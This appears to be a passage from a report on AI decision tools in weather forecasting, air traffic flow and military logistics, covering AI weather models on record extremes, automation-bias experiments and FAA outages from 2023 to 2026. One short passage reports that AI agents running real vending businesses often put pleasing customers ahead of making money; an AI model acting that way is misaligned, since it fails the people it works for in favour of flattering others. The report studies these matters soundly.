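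Weather forecasting offers much better evidence about rare events, because meteorologists have detailed records of past weather around the world. An AI weather model learns from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather on a global grid. During training, the model receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts its state some hours later. A program compares the prediction with the reanalysis and adjusts the model to reduce the error, repeating this across decades of weather. To forecast several days ahead, the model repeatedly uses its latest prediction as the starting point for the next one. A physics-based model instead uses the equations that govern air, heat and moisture to calculate how they will move.

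Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested how AI models forecast weather more extreme than any in their training data. They looked for places where the temperature or wind speed in 2020 broke the local record for that month from 1979 to 2017, the models' training period. They found about 163,000 heat records, 33,000 cold records and 53,000 wind records, although a single heatwave can set records in many neighbouring grid cells.

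One experiment compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Over the whole year, the AI models forecast wind better than HRES, and all but Pangu-Weather forecast temperature better. For record-breaking weather alone, HRES was more accurate at almost every lead time. The more the weather exceeded the previous record, the more the AI models underestimated it. Zhang compared this to an "implicit ceiling" in the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*.

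The three weather models tended to make errors on the same events, possibly because they were trained on the same data. The language models in the earlier tests also tended to share errors.

Two papers from October 2026 complicate this result. One problem is that a single-number forecast can hide the chance of a record. Suppose tomorrow will be 34°C with 80% probability and 41°C with 20% probability, and the record is 40°C. Developers usually train models like GraphCast to minimise squared error, and the forecast that does this is the average, 35.4°C, which is well below the record. A single run of a physics-based model will predict either 34°C or 41°C, so it will sometimes forecast a record, but often on the wrong day.

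Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted both missed records and false alarms in forecasts for 2022 in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*. Zhang's earlier comparison had focused on days when a record occurred, which does not penalise false alarms. However, a check based on days when a model forecast a record had also favoured HRES. The figures below convert the new paper's percentages into counts for every 100 heat records that occurred.

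| Model | Records forecast | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

Which model is best depends on how harmful each type of error is. HRES misses 26 fewer records than Aurora but raises 88 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a missed record is more than about 3.3 times as harmful as a false alarm (88/26, calculated from unrounded figures).

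This matters for a shared forecast because hot air gives aircraft less lift, so they have to carry less on very hot days. If an airlift planner fails to anticipate record heat, the crew may have to leave urgent cargo behind at the last minute. After a false alarm, the aircraft takes off with some unused space. For a civil planner, a false alarm could delay many flights needlessly. The two agencies might reasonably want different forecasts of the same afternoon, so a forecast tuned for one could serve the other badly.

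The other October paper, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026), tests forecasts that give probabilities instead of a single number. Weather services usually produce these by running a model many times from slightly different starting points to get an ensemble of forecasts. If 10 out of 50 forecasts exceed the record, the chance of a record is about 20%. The paper compares two AI systems that produce ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for 2022.

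The AI models predicted record heat better than the physics-based ensemble. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made. The figure was 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for WeatherGen. When London broke its heat record on 19 July 2022, all 50 physics-based forecasts made 12 hours earlier were too cool. The AI ensembles, especially WeatherGen, gave substantial probability to temperatures near the one that occurred.

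Weather services normally correct their raw forecasts using past errors. When Wessel and colleagues did this for the physics-based ensemble, it missed about as few records as the AI models, but its probabilities for extreme heat were still less accurate. The size of the AI models' advantage also depends on which dataset is used to represent the actual weather. Two standard datasets contained about 623,000 and 796,000 heat records for 2022 and agreed on only 317,000 of them. The AI models did clearly better when judged against one dataset, but results against the other were mixed. They also did better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, though by a smaller margin. They still missed 50% to 52% of the station records, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble.

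So it's no longer true that AI weather models in general do worse on record heat, at least on the evidence of one year. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested several AI models on 178 tropical cyclones. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted the location better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could compare. But it tended to underestimate the strongest winds, which ECMWF's ensemble predicted more accurately. An airlift planner could use FGN to decide which airfields to avoid, but should be more careful about using it to judge whether parked aircraft will survive the wind.

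These results don't show whether AI would help with the storm over Boston. The test of heat records used forecasts at 12-hour intervals on a grid with cells up to 28 kilometres across. A flow manager needs to know whether a line of thunderstorms will clear one airport at 15:00 or at 19:00. A model could predict heatwaves very well three days ahead and still get that timing wrong.

### Average days, bad days and long runs

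AI often did better than its competitors on average, but the competitors varied a lot in strength. AI was compared with one of the best physics-based models in the world in weather forecasting, and with students in the beer game. Long and colleagues argue from earlier research that experienced managers do about as well at the game as students, but a real supply agency has software and years of records that neither group had. In air traffic, the agents failed to meet the standard required of human trainees.

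Only the weather researchers had enough rare events to measure how performance changes in unusual conditions. Zhang and colleagues found that it can change enough to reverse the ranking, and later work shows that a different type of AI model can reverse it again. Nobody could have inferred either result from the average scores. The traffic and supply experiments show little about how unusual conditions affect performance, because three exam exercises can't include many unusual situations and the beer game has no closed ports, destroyed stock or enemy action. A logistics agency could start to measure this by replaying past crises with the data available at the time and comparing the AI's orders with what the units turned out to need.

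Long runs cause a different problem, because early decisions affect later ones. In supply planning, a model that places a bad order on Monday may still be dealing with the consequences on Friday. Tests of single decisions will therefore underestimate the risk. Errors in weather forecasts need not carry over in this way, because forecasters start again from new observations. An agency could similarly reduce the risk in supply planning by regularly correcting the model's figures with a physical stock count.

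Simulators also contain only the problems their designers thought of. Simulated customers don't invent requests to get free goods, and simulated clerks don't enter the wrong stock number on a busy day. When Andon Labs let AI agents run real vending businesses, none made a meaningful profit despite regular help from staff, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents often put pleasing customers ahead of making money. They used 2025 models, and newer ones may do better, but the company learned how real customers affected the agents only by having the agents serve them. Simulations are even less informative about war, because an enemy will look for whatever the designers left out.

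No experiment described here had one model handle all three functions, so none measured how often failures in those functions would coincide. To measure this, researchers could have one model make the flow, airlift and supply decisions for a simulated storm, then repeat the exercise with a different model for each function. The number of days on which two or three functions failed together would give a first estimate of β, the shared fraction of failures.

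If each function failed on 1% of days, 1,000 simulated days would produce only about ten failures of each, so the researchers would need to simulate several thousand days. Project Bluebird's digital twin could simulate 1,000 days in five days at its top speed, although waiting for a language model's answers would slow it down. The researchers would also have to include days with storms that are hard to forecast, since a shared model is most likely to cause errors in all three functions on those days.

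## Experiments on people supervising automation

The FAA's assurance that people make the final decision about SMART's advice is useful only if they notice when the advice is wrong. Psychologists were testing how well people notice a machine's errors long before language models existed. Automation bias is their term for the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine failed to report it. For example, a flow manager might overlook a line of storms that SMART did not flag. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's wrong advice even though other information contradicts it. The manager might approve a route that the weather radar shows is blocked.

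### Trusting the aid over the gauges

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka had 80 students fly a simplified simulator. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. They had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. Skitka warned these students that the aid sometimes made mistakes but the map and gauges never did.

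Each session contained 100 events. The aid was right about 88 of them, missed six and gave a wrong instruction on the other six. Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed, while students without it overlooked 0.18 of them. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

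Even so, the aid raised the average score from about 84 correct responses to 89. It prevented roughly 11 errors on the ordinary events and caused about six on the 12 events where it was wrong. If an error on one of those 12 did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an error on an ordinary event, the aid would have increased the total harm. A planning tool could involve the same trade-off, because the storms it fails to predict may be the most disruptive.

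On average, the students underestimated the aid: they thought it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. But those who felt that it had relieved them of responsibility for the map and gauges made more errors of both kinds. So a reviewer can know that a tool makes mistakes and still leave the checking to it.

Professional controllers, who have much more practice than students, may also miss what the software misses. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers in a simulator a tool that warned of conflicts between aircraft. When the tool was reliable, the controllers did better and had a lower mental workload. When it was inaccurate, they were worse at detecting one particular conflict than they were without the tool. A single conflict is too little evidence to estimate an error rate.

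### Harder cases and less practice

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why people may be poorly prepared to take over when an automated system fails. Her paper is an argument about industrial plants and cockpits, not an experiment. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. Because the software handles routine operation, the operator gets less practice, yet has to step in when something unusual has gone wrong and more skill than average is needed.

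Without regular practice, people become clumsier at physical skills and find knowledge harder to recall. In one simulation of air traffic control, participants who were better at spotting conflicts by hand intervened faster and more accurately when the automation failed. But their manual skill explained only part of the difference, so practice alone may not be enough.

Bainbridge also worried that the first people to supervise an automated plant rely on skills from running it manually, which their successors won't have. SMART's first reviewers learned to manage traffic without it. Even if a trial showed that these reviewers catch most of SMART's mistakes, planners who join in ten years might not do as well.

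A second problem is that situation awareness takes time to build. Operators who ran plants manually would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly must act knowing much less. In the air traffic sector described earlier, each aircraft stayed for about 12 minutes. If a controller took 15 minutes to build a picture of the traffic, every aircraft present at the start would already have left.

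According to Bainbridge, people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens, so constant watching is not a good solution. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the readings instead, but somebody then has to notice if the alarm stops working.

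Quiet failures are especially easy to miss. In a 1968 flight simulator experiment, pilots missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped controlling the aircraft, but only five of 216 in which it made the aircraft drift slowly. A warning light reduced the number of misses. A planning tool that keeps showing an hour-old storm map resembles the first kind of failure, because nothing on the screen moves to attract attention.

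Finally, the reviewer may have no way to check the answer. If an agency buys software because it can weigh more information than a person can, a person cannot repeat the calculation. Bainbridge called reviewing such answers an "impossible task", since the reviewer can judge only whether they seem acceptable. A planner reviewing a SMART recommendation can't go through 200 data streams, but can still check whether the route crosses closed airspace.

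### From showing information to choosing an action

These problems seem to get worse as software takes over more of the job. A meta-analysis published in 2014 combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. More automation could mean that the software worked with less human input or did more stages of the work, from collecting information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

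For each experiment, the researchers ranked the versions by how much they automated and by how well people performed with them, then measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A score of +1 means that performance rose with every step up in automation, and −1 means that it fell with every step.

| Measure | Experiments | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
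| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people reported it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation tended to help during normal operation and make breakdowns worse. The workload result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and differed sharply between experiments.

The pattern was stronger in six experiments comparing software that only analysed information with software that also chose an action. The average score was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down, probably because people who choose the action themselves have to keep track of the situation. Transcom's daily summary only informs its readers, whereas SMART recommends routes, so SMART's users may have more trouble when it stops working.

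The −0.90 figure deserves some caution because it appears to rest on only two experiments, both by members of the team that wrote the meta-analysis. Most of the 18 experiments used students, and only three used experts. Metzger and Parasuraman's experiments with controllers, which were among the 18, scored zero on performance both when the automation worked and after it broke down.

Jamieson and Skraaning object more broadly to using this kind of experiment to predict performance in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from simple tests. This is a good reason not to put the scores into a safety case, but it doesn't strengthen the FAA's assurance, because nobody can assume that reviewers will catch the errors in an unpredictable workplace.

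### Too much trust and too little

Military reviewers can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults from nine countries for both mistakes. Participants identified an aircraft, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Because they answered before receiving the advice, Horowitz and Kahn could see how it changed their answers.

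People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm's advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The study compared different people and did not follow anyone through training. But if the same pattern holds as people learn, a short introductory course could move staff from trusting AI too little to trusting it too much.

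Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and judged better when to trust the algorithm. This is encouraging, because military training could plausibly have had the opposite effect by teaching officers to decide quickly and rely on their equipment.

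It is hard to tell whether training caused the difference, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove it did. West Point selects its students, and fewer than half of the 529 cadets contacted completed the survey. The cadets took it in May 2025, about two years after Horowitz and Kahn reported their results for the public. Many people became more familiar with AI in that time, which could explain some of the gap.

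The task was also much easier to review than a plan from a language model. A cadet can look at a picture again to see whether the algorithm named the right target, but an officer reading a two-page airlift plan has to check dozens of claims about crews, fuel and airfields. A false claim may be written as fluently as the true ones. Kahn and colleagues note that AI errors now often look plausible, which makes excessive trust a greater concern.

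Past accidents show that people can cause deaths by trusting automation too much or by wrongly rejecting it. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute these partly to errors in the system's automated identification and partly to an organisation that defaulted to the system's automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

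Air traffic controllers can also reject sound advice, for instance because the software would resolve a conflict differently than they would. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) explored whether controllers would accept automation more readily if it adapted to them individually. This might reduce needless rejections, but software that always proposes what the controller would have done will tend to repeat the controller's mistakes rather than warn of them.

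### Better advice, weaker review

Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors as a tool improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The following example uses assumed rates to show what this could mean for an agency.

Suppose 1% of a tool's recommendations are wrong and reviewers catch 70% of the errors. Out of 100,000 recommendations, 1,000 are wrong and reviewers miss 300 of them. The supplier then improves the tool so that only 0.1% of recommendations are wrong, but reviewers become less careful and catch only 40% of the errors. Out of 100,000 recommendations, 100 are now wrong and reviewers miss 60 of them.

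Even so, only a fifth as many errors get past review with the better tool. If reviewers approved everything, just 0.1% of its recommendations would be wrong, a lower error rate than the old tool achieved with careful reviewers. An agency should therefore not keep a worse tool just to keep its staff alert. But the reviewers now remove 40 errors instead of 700, so a safety case that still assumed they caught 70% would be wrong.

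The comparison also treats all errors as equally harmful. If the supplier fixed the easy mistakes and left those involving rare storms, the remaining 60 errors could be worse on average than the earlier 300, but they would have to be at least five times as harmful to cancel out the improvement.

False alarms may be one reason reviewers would become less effective. Suppose they also object to 5% of good recommendations. With the old tool, they make about 5,650 objections, of which 700, or about one in eight, are correct. With the better tool, they make about 5,035 objections, of which only 40, or fewer than one in 100, are correct. A manager who overruled every objection would then almost always be right, but would let through every error the reviewers had found.

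The better tool may leave staff less prepared for an outage. Suppose its users have lost so much practice that they get 10% of plans wrong when it is down, compared with 2% for users of the old tool. If each tool is down 1% of the time, the overall error rate is about 0.16% with the better tool and 0.32% with the old one. If both are down more than about 3% of the time, or 11 days a year, the better tool leads to more errors overall. Even with shorter outages, many of the errors with the better tool would occur on the same few days, when other staff would be too busy to correct them.

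### Several reviewers with one picture

SMART's recommendations pass through several groups of people, but this catches more errors than a single reviewer would only if the reviewers miss different errors. If three reviewers each caught 70% of errors independently, only 2.7% of errors would get past all three (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If all three missed the same 30% because nothing on their shared display revealed those errors, 30% would get past them, the same as with one reviewer.

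In another experiment with the flight simulator, Skitka directly tested the value of a second person. Of the 144 students who took part, 48 worked alone and the rest worked in 48 pairs, all with the automated aid. Both students in each pair were responsible for monitoring the instruments. One flew and pressed the buttons, while the other also did multiplication problems to imitate a co-pilot's workload.

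The second student made no detectable difference to either kind of error. Across all crews, students averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors per crew, each out of a possible six. If two people had checked each wrong instruction independently, and either could have stopped it, pairs should have followed only about 1.8 of the six. Skitka also mentions a companion study in which pilots flying in pairs still showed automation bias, though it had no solo pilots for comparison.

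People may also put in less effort when others share the responsibility, an effect psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people had to spot brief flashes on a screen. Groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. In a chain of approvals, a local manager and the command center may each rely on the other to check the weather.

An extra reviewer is more useful if they have information the others lack. A local manager who hears from pilots that a storm has reached the proposed route can catch an error that the shared display doesn't show. If such reports exposed half of the hidden errors, the share of errors getting through would fall from 30% to 15%. A fourth person looking at the same display would help much less.

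### Training, warnings and clear roles

Skitka also used the experiment with pairs to compare three kinds of training. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and a second group learned that they had to. The third group also had to check every instruction, and learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

Students who learned about the errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for those who learned only that they must check and 3.84 for those who learned that they could. That was about a third fewer than with the weakest training, but still 43% of the wrong instructions. Training had no detectable effect on omission errors, perhaps because people have no instruction to question when the automation misses an event.

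Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions did not help either. When a prompt appears every time, a reviewer cannot use it to identify which instruction is likely to be wrong. With a stated probability, like the 70% chance of clear skies in the earlier Boston example, a planner can judge how much to rely on a particular forecast.

Some evidence suggests that information about reliability affects people's decisions. Horowitz and Kahn found that decisions depended on whether they described the source of advice as highly competent or less competent. However, a label such as "97% accurate" can mislead people if the tool's accuracy varies between situations. It may be true of a year's forecasts but badly wrong for record heat. The 2014 meta-analysis found no sign that better displays help people cope with failures, but it had too few experiments to rule out a benefit.

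The evidence on clear authority is weaker. In Skitka's first experiment, students who felt the aid had taken over their responsibility made more errors, which suggests that agencies should make clear who has to check what. But this is only a correlation. The pairs in the later experiment also did no better than individuals, even though both members knew they had to monitor the instruments.

A reviewer with clear authority also needs time to use it. A planner who has to approve 60 reroutes in an hour and needs five minutes to check each one properly can check only 12. If the planner picks those 12 at random and a proper check catches 70% of errors, the review catches just 14% of all errors, even though the planner has the formal right to reject any reroute.

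One way to make reviewers think for themselves is to ask for their own answer before showing them the machine's, as Horowitz and Kahn did in their survey, but this takes more time. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. Planners could use this method for a sample of recommendations, or for those likely to do the most harm if wrong, but probably not for every reroute during a storm.

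Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because they give operators the fewest chances to learn on the job. Agencies may still be tempted to cut training once a tool works well, since staff rarely have to correct it.

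## Outages in air traffic and logistics systems

The outages described here came from network equipment, telecom lines and a damaged database file, not from general-purpose AI. They are relevant because they show how faults get past backups in working systems and what staff do while they look for the cause. All of them affected American air traffic control, so any lessons for military logistics are inferences.

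### One device in Arkansas

On Friday 13 November 2026, the FAA stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours because of a fault in the network that carries radar data and radio calls between its sites. The defence contractor L3Harris owns and runs the network. L3Harris (2025) advertised in a sales brochure that one private backbone carried all of the FAA's Internet Protocol (IP) traffic.

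The contractor is replacing the network's copper lines with optical fibre. Older FAA equipment cannot use the new lines directly, so technicians install devices that translate between the two. On 21 October a technician tried to install one at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, and failed. He returned on 13 November and had trouble again, because the main fibre line had a fault that he did not know about. Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports that Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December that the technician then forced the change through. WPXI's *FAA leader to face Congress* reports that officials described the technician as an Air Force veteran who had done the same work many times.

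The installation flooded a backup copper line with messages, and the flood spread through the network. The FAA counted about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and named El Dorado and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, as possible sources, according to Business Standard's *US aviation shutdown explained*. Duffy told a Senate panel on 2 December that the new device had caused a "loop of data", according to KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*. In a loop, equipment keeps receiving messages it has already sent on and sends them on again. Traffic grows quickly if each pass also makes copies. A message that doubled on every pass would become more than a million after 20 passes.

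A thousand attempts in four or five seconds is only 200 to 250 a second. Duffy said the newer routers stayed up, but the flood overwhelmed Cisco equipment that he dated to 2001 (Burke, 2026, *FAA Air Traffic Ground Stop Investigation*). Radar and radio signals then became intermittent at 17 of the 22 en route centers and at several facilities that guide aircraft near airports. WPXI reported that the problem sometimes affected both the main and backup lines.

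A senator asked Duffy why anyone was doing this work on a busy Friday afternoon. Duffy replied that his department had considered El Dorado a very remote site where the work would have little or no effect on national airspace.

### Keeping 3,500 aircraft safe

About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the FAA stopped departures. Controllers guided them to landing using the radar feeds and radio frequencies that still worked. With almost no new departures, the number of aircraft they had to handle fell with each landing. The FAA let critical military, police and emergency flights continue, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*.

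L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and Amarillo, and technicians switched off a broadcasting function on about 60 similar devices as a precaution. The FAA said it tested its systems thoroughly before letting flights resume.

Finding the source took hours. An FAA employee helped trace the trouble to El Dorado, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*. Cisco wrote in its review that L3Harris had prolonged the outage by being slow to detect the instability. Duffy said the contractor had "wholly insufficient equipment" for monitoring the network, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*. L3Harris said its operations center is fully staffed at all hours.

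News reports put the length of the ground stop at between four and nearly five hours, mostly because they start counting at different times. The FAA said the trouble began at about 3:30 pm Eastern time, while Duffy said 3:36, according to Financial Express' *US FAA ground stop*. The order to stop departures came at 3:54, according to an Al Jazeera report cited by The Vanguard USA (2026), and the FAA lifted it at about 8:15. By those times, the ground stop lasted about 4 hours and 21 minutes and the whole disruption about 4 hours and 45 minutes. Military & Aerospace Electronics gives 3:30 as the time of the order, possibly because it treated the start of the trouble and the order as one event.

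The cancellation counts differ partly because they cover different periods. About 7,000 flights had been cancelled by 9 pm on Friday and nearly 10,000 by 11:30 pm. The FAA later counted 12,462 for the whole day, including 9,082 by major airlines, while the tracking site FlightAware counted 9,132. The two may have counted different sets of airlines. The largest figure, more than 18,000, covers three days. It is consistent with the FAA's count for Friday, since airlines cancelled more than 5,000 flights on Saturday.

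These totals overstate the effect of the ground stop because they include flights that airlines would have cancelled anyway. Nearly 7,000 US flights had run late the day before. Even so, a stop of a few hours caused days of disruption because it left aircraft and crews in the wrong places.

### What went wrong, according to each company

L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which makes the new Juniper devices, said its product had worked as L3Harris configured it, according to *L3Harris Technologies* (Burke, 2026). HPE's chief executive, Antonio Neri, said the product was not a router. In an interview for *CEO Antonio Neri Says HPE Circuit To Packet Device Worked 'As Configured'* (Burke, 2026), he said someone had enabled multicasting, which sends the same message to many recipients,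 although this job did not require it.

Cisco, whose older routers failed, also pointed to the configuration. It wrote that L3Harris had put devices with a broadcasting feature in the wrong places. The feature belongs near the center of a network, but El Dorado is at the edge.

The government's two main witnesses also gave different accounts. Duffy called the outage "our vendor's error" and said the router itself was sound, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. Bedford also blamed a bad installation, but said it had revealed a design flaw that nobody noticed until three elements combined.

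These accounts can be reconciled. If L3Harris left an unnecessary feature switched on, the new device could have sent traffic that the old routers were unable to handle, which L3Harris could call an incompatibility and HPE a configuration error. The remaining disagreement is about who should have prevented the problem. L3Harris configured the device, but the FAA also has a role in testing new equipment, and Duffy accepted that his department should have supervised the contractor better.

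The companies had not publicly agreed on whose software needed changing. WPXI reported that L3Harris had asked the maker of the new devices for a modification. HPE said the request did not concern a router it makes, and the Wall Street Journal's sources said L3Harris had asked Cisco.

Duffy also complained that L3Harris would not hand over its logs, the automatic records of what the equipment did. "I can't get the logs because they own it," he said. L3Harris replied that it had given the FAA full access, and that officials had begun reading the logs at its headquarters on 14 November. Both statements could be true if the FAA could read the logs there but had no copy. Duffy has asked his department's inspector general to investigate.

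The FAA had extended SMART, a new AI tool, to the whole country three days before the outage, so people asked whether it was responsible. Air Space Intelligence denied that SMART, any of its other products or its work with the FAA had caused the ground stop, according to Montana Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026). Transportation and FAA leaders also ruled out a link, according to WTVF's *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*. The company and the FAA both had an interest in denying a link, but L3Harris, HPE and Cisco all had reasons to blame somebody else, and none of them mentioned SMART in their published accounts.

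### Sixty-eight successes

Officials said technicians had installed the same kind of device at least 68 times without problems. By the method used earlier for SMART's reroutes, 68 successes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 4%. Thirteen senators wrote that L3Harris planned to convert 3,648 routers to Juniper devices, according to AVweb's *Senators Urge FAA to Pause Router Installations Following Ground Stop*. At a 4% failure rate, roughly 150 of those installations would go wrong.

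The earlier installations may also have been easier. If none of those sites had a faulty main line, the 68 successes were not evidence of what would happen at a site that did. A smooth installation also did not prove that a device was safe. The one in Amarillo also malfunctioned, a few weeks after it was installed, according to WPXI.

Replacing equipment one site at a time normally limits damage, because technicians can stop when a device fails, but this works only if the failure stays at that site. At El Dorado the failure spread because the network connected a remote radio site to en route centers across the country.

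An agency that introduces an AI tool one office at a time faces the same problem. A trial in one office protects the others if each office runs its own copy, but much less if the trial office sends its output to everyone, for example by writing revised arrival times into a shared traffic database.

### Backups that did not help

The FAA stopped departures nationwide on 11 January 2023, when the system that sends pilots safety notices before a flight failed. These notices might warn of a closed runway or a broken navigation aid. The system had begun to malfunction the previous afternoon, and the FAA found the same corrupted file in both the main system and the backup, according to AVweb's *NOTAM System Outage Halts U.S. Flights*. Technicians restarted the system, and the next morning the FAA halted departures for 90 minutes. It later concluded that contract workers had accidentally deleted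 files.

Muntean and Wallace (2023) reported in *FAA system outage causes thousands of flight delays and cancellations* that airlines had delayed more than 9,500 flights and cancelled more than 1,300 by that evening. The notice system is separate from the one controllers use to keep aircraft apart. Pete Buttigieg, then transportation secretary, said the FAA had acted as a precaution. Canada's notice system also failed for nearly three hours that day, but flights were not affected.

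A backup that constantly copies the main system is useful if a machine breaks because it has the latest data, but it also soon copies any damaged data. A copy from the previous day might have been undamaged but would have lacked the newest notices, which could be the ones a pilot most needs.

At Philadelphia on 21 September 2026, the day the FAA launched SMART, the main and backup lines failed for unrelated reasons. A circuit blew at the facility, which also handles traffic for Newark. Staff tried to switch to the backup line but found that an Amtrak construction crew had accidentally cut it, Texas Public Radio reported. The FAA paused flights in the Northeast, including at John F. Kennedy and LaGuardia.

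A backup can be fully independent but still useless if nobody notices that it is broken. Suppose a backup line breaks once every ten years on average, and staff discover this only when they test it. With one test a year, a break goes unnoticed for about six months on average, so the line is out of order about 5% of the time. Weekly tests reduce this to about 0.1%. Manual planning used as a fallback for an AI tool also needs regular tests.

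In September 2025, several failures in a telecom company's data service cut off the facility that handles aircraft near Dallas, and the FAA held flights at two airports for about five hours. The agency said that L3Harris had not made sure the backups worked, according to CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*.

| Outage | Trigger | Why the backup did not help | Flights held |
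|---|---|---|---|
| Notice system, January 2023 | Contract workers deleted files | It contained the same corrupted file | Nationwide, 90 minutes |
| Dallas, September 2025 | Several failures in a data service | L3Harris had not made sure it worked | Two airports, about five hours |
| Philadelphia, September 2026 | A circuit blew | A construction crew had cut the line | Parts of the Northeast |
| Nationwide, November 2026 | A new device flooded the network | The flood disrupted main and backup lines | Nationwide, over four hours |

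Each of these backups failed for a different reason, so no single improvement would have prevented all four outages. L3Harris advertises that it connects 20 en route centers through two rings of cable with separate routes into the buildings. That should protect a center if a construction crew cuts one cable, but it would not stop a flood of messages that can travel along both rings. Testing the backup more often would have helped at Philadelphia, and probably in Dallas, but testing the notice system's backup the week before its outage would have found nothing wrong.

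In every case the FAA kept people safe by keeping aircraft on the ground, which did not depend on the backups. The backups were meant to keep flights moving. A government buying an AI system could easily confuse safety with reliability. A second data center may keep the planning tool running through a power cut, but it does not make the tool's advice safe.

### Visible and silent failures

A failure is visible if staff notice it without checking the system's answers, such as when a screen goes blank or a radio cuts out. In a silent failure, the answers arrive on time and look normal but are wrong.

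The November outage was mostly visible to controllers, who could tell that their radar and radio signals were coming and going. The FAA stopped departures 18 minutes after the time Duffy gave for the start of the trouble. It did not need to know about El Dorado to do this, and the explanation came much later.

Some parts of the outages were harder to notice. Regina Harling, a passenger at Dallas Fort Worth, waited for hours in November before she learned of the ground stop from the news on her phone. Montana Public Radio reported that the sign in front of her still showed boarding in 16 minutes. Nothing on the sign indicated that it was wrong. In January 2023, Buttigieg said, pilots' safety notices had "irregularities" overnight, several hours before the FAA stopped departures.

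Bad recommendations from an AI planning tool are harder to identify than an outage. If the tool crashes for four hours, planners know which four hours they have to cover. But suppose it makes 20 recommendations an hour, and a fault that nobody notices for 30 days makes 5% of them wrong. Of the 14,400 recommendations made in that time, 720 will be bad. When planners discover the fault, they still will not know which 720, and they will already have acted on many of them.

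A planning tool can also hide a fault that controllers would notice. In November, controllers saw a radar signal come and go and knew not to trust it. If a planning tool received the same signal, it might fill the gaps with each aircraft's last known position and display a complete map. For an airliner flying at 480 knots, a position five minutes old would be 40 nautical miles out. A planner using that map would have less warning of the fault than the controllers had. Designers can prevent this by marking old data on the screen, provided they anticipate the problem.

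### How long a silent failure can last

An agency can find silent failures by comparing forecasts with what happened, but this takes time. Suppose 1% of a tool's forecasts are normally bad and a hidden fault raises this to 3%. Staff check forecasts in batches of 100 and investigate when a batch contains four or more bad ones. They would investigate about 2% of batches if the tool had no fault and about 35% if it did, so finding the fault would take about three batches on average.

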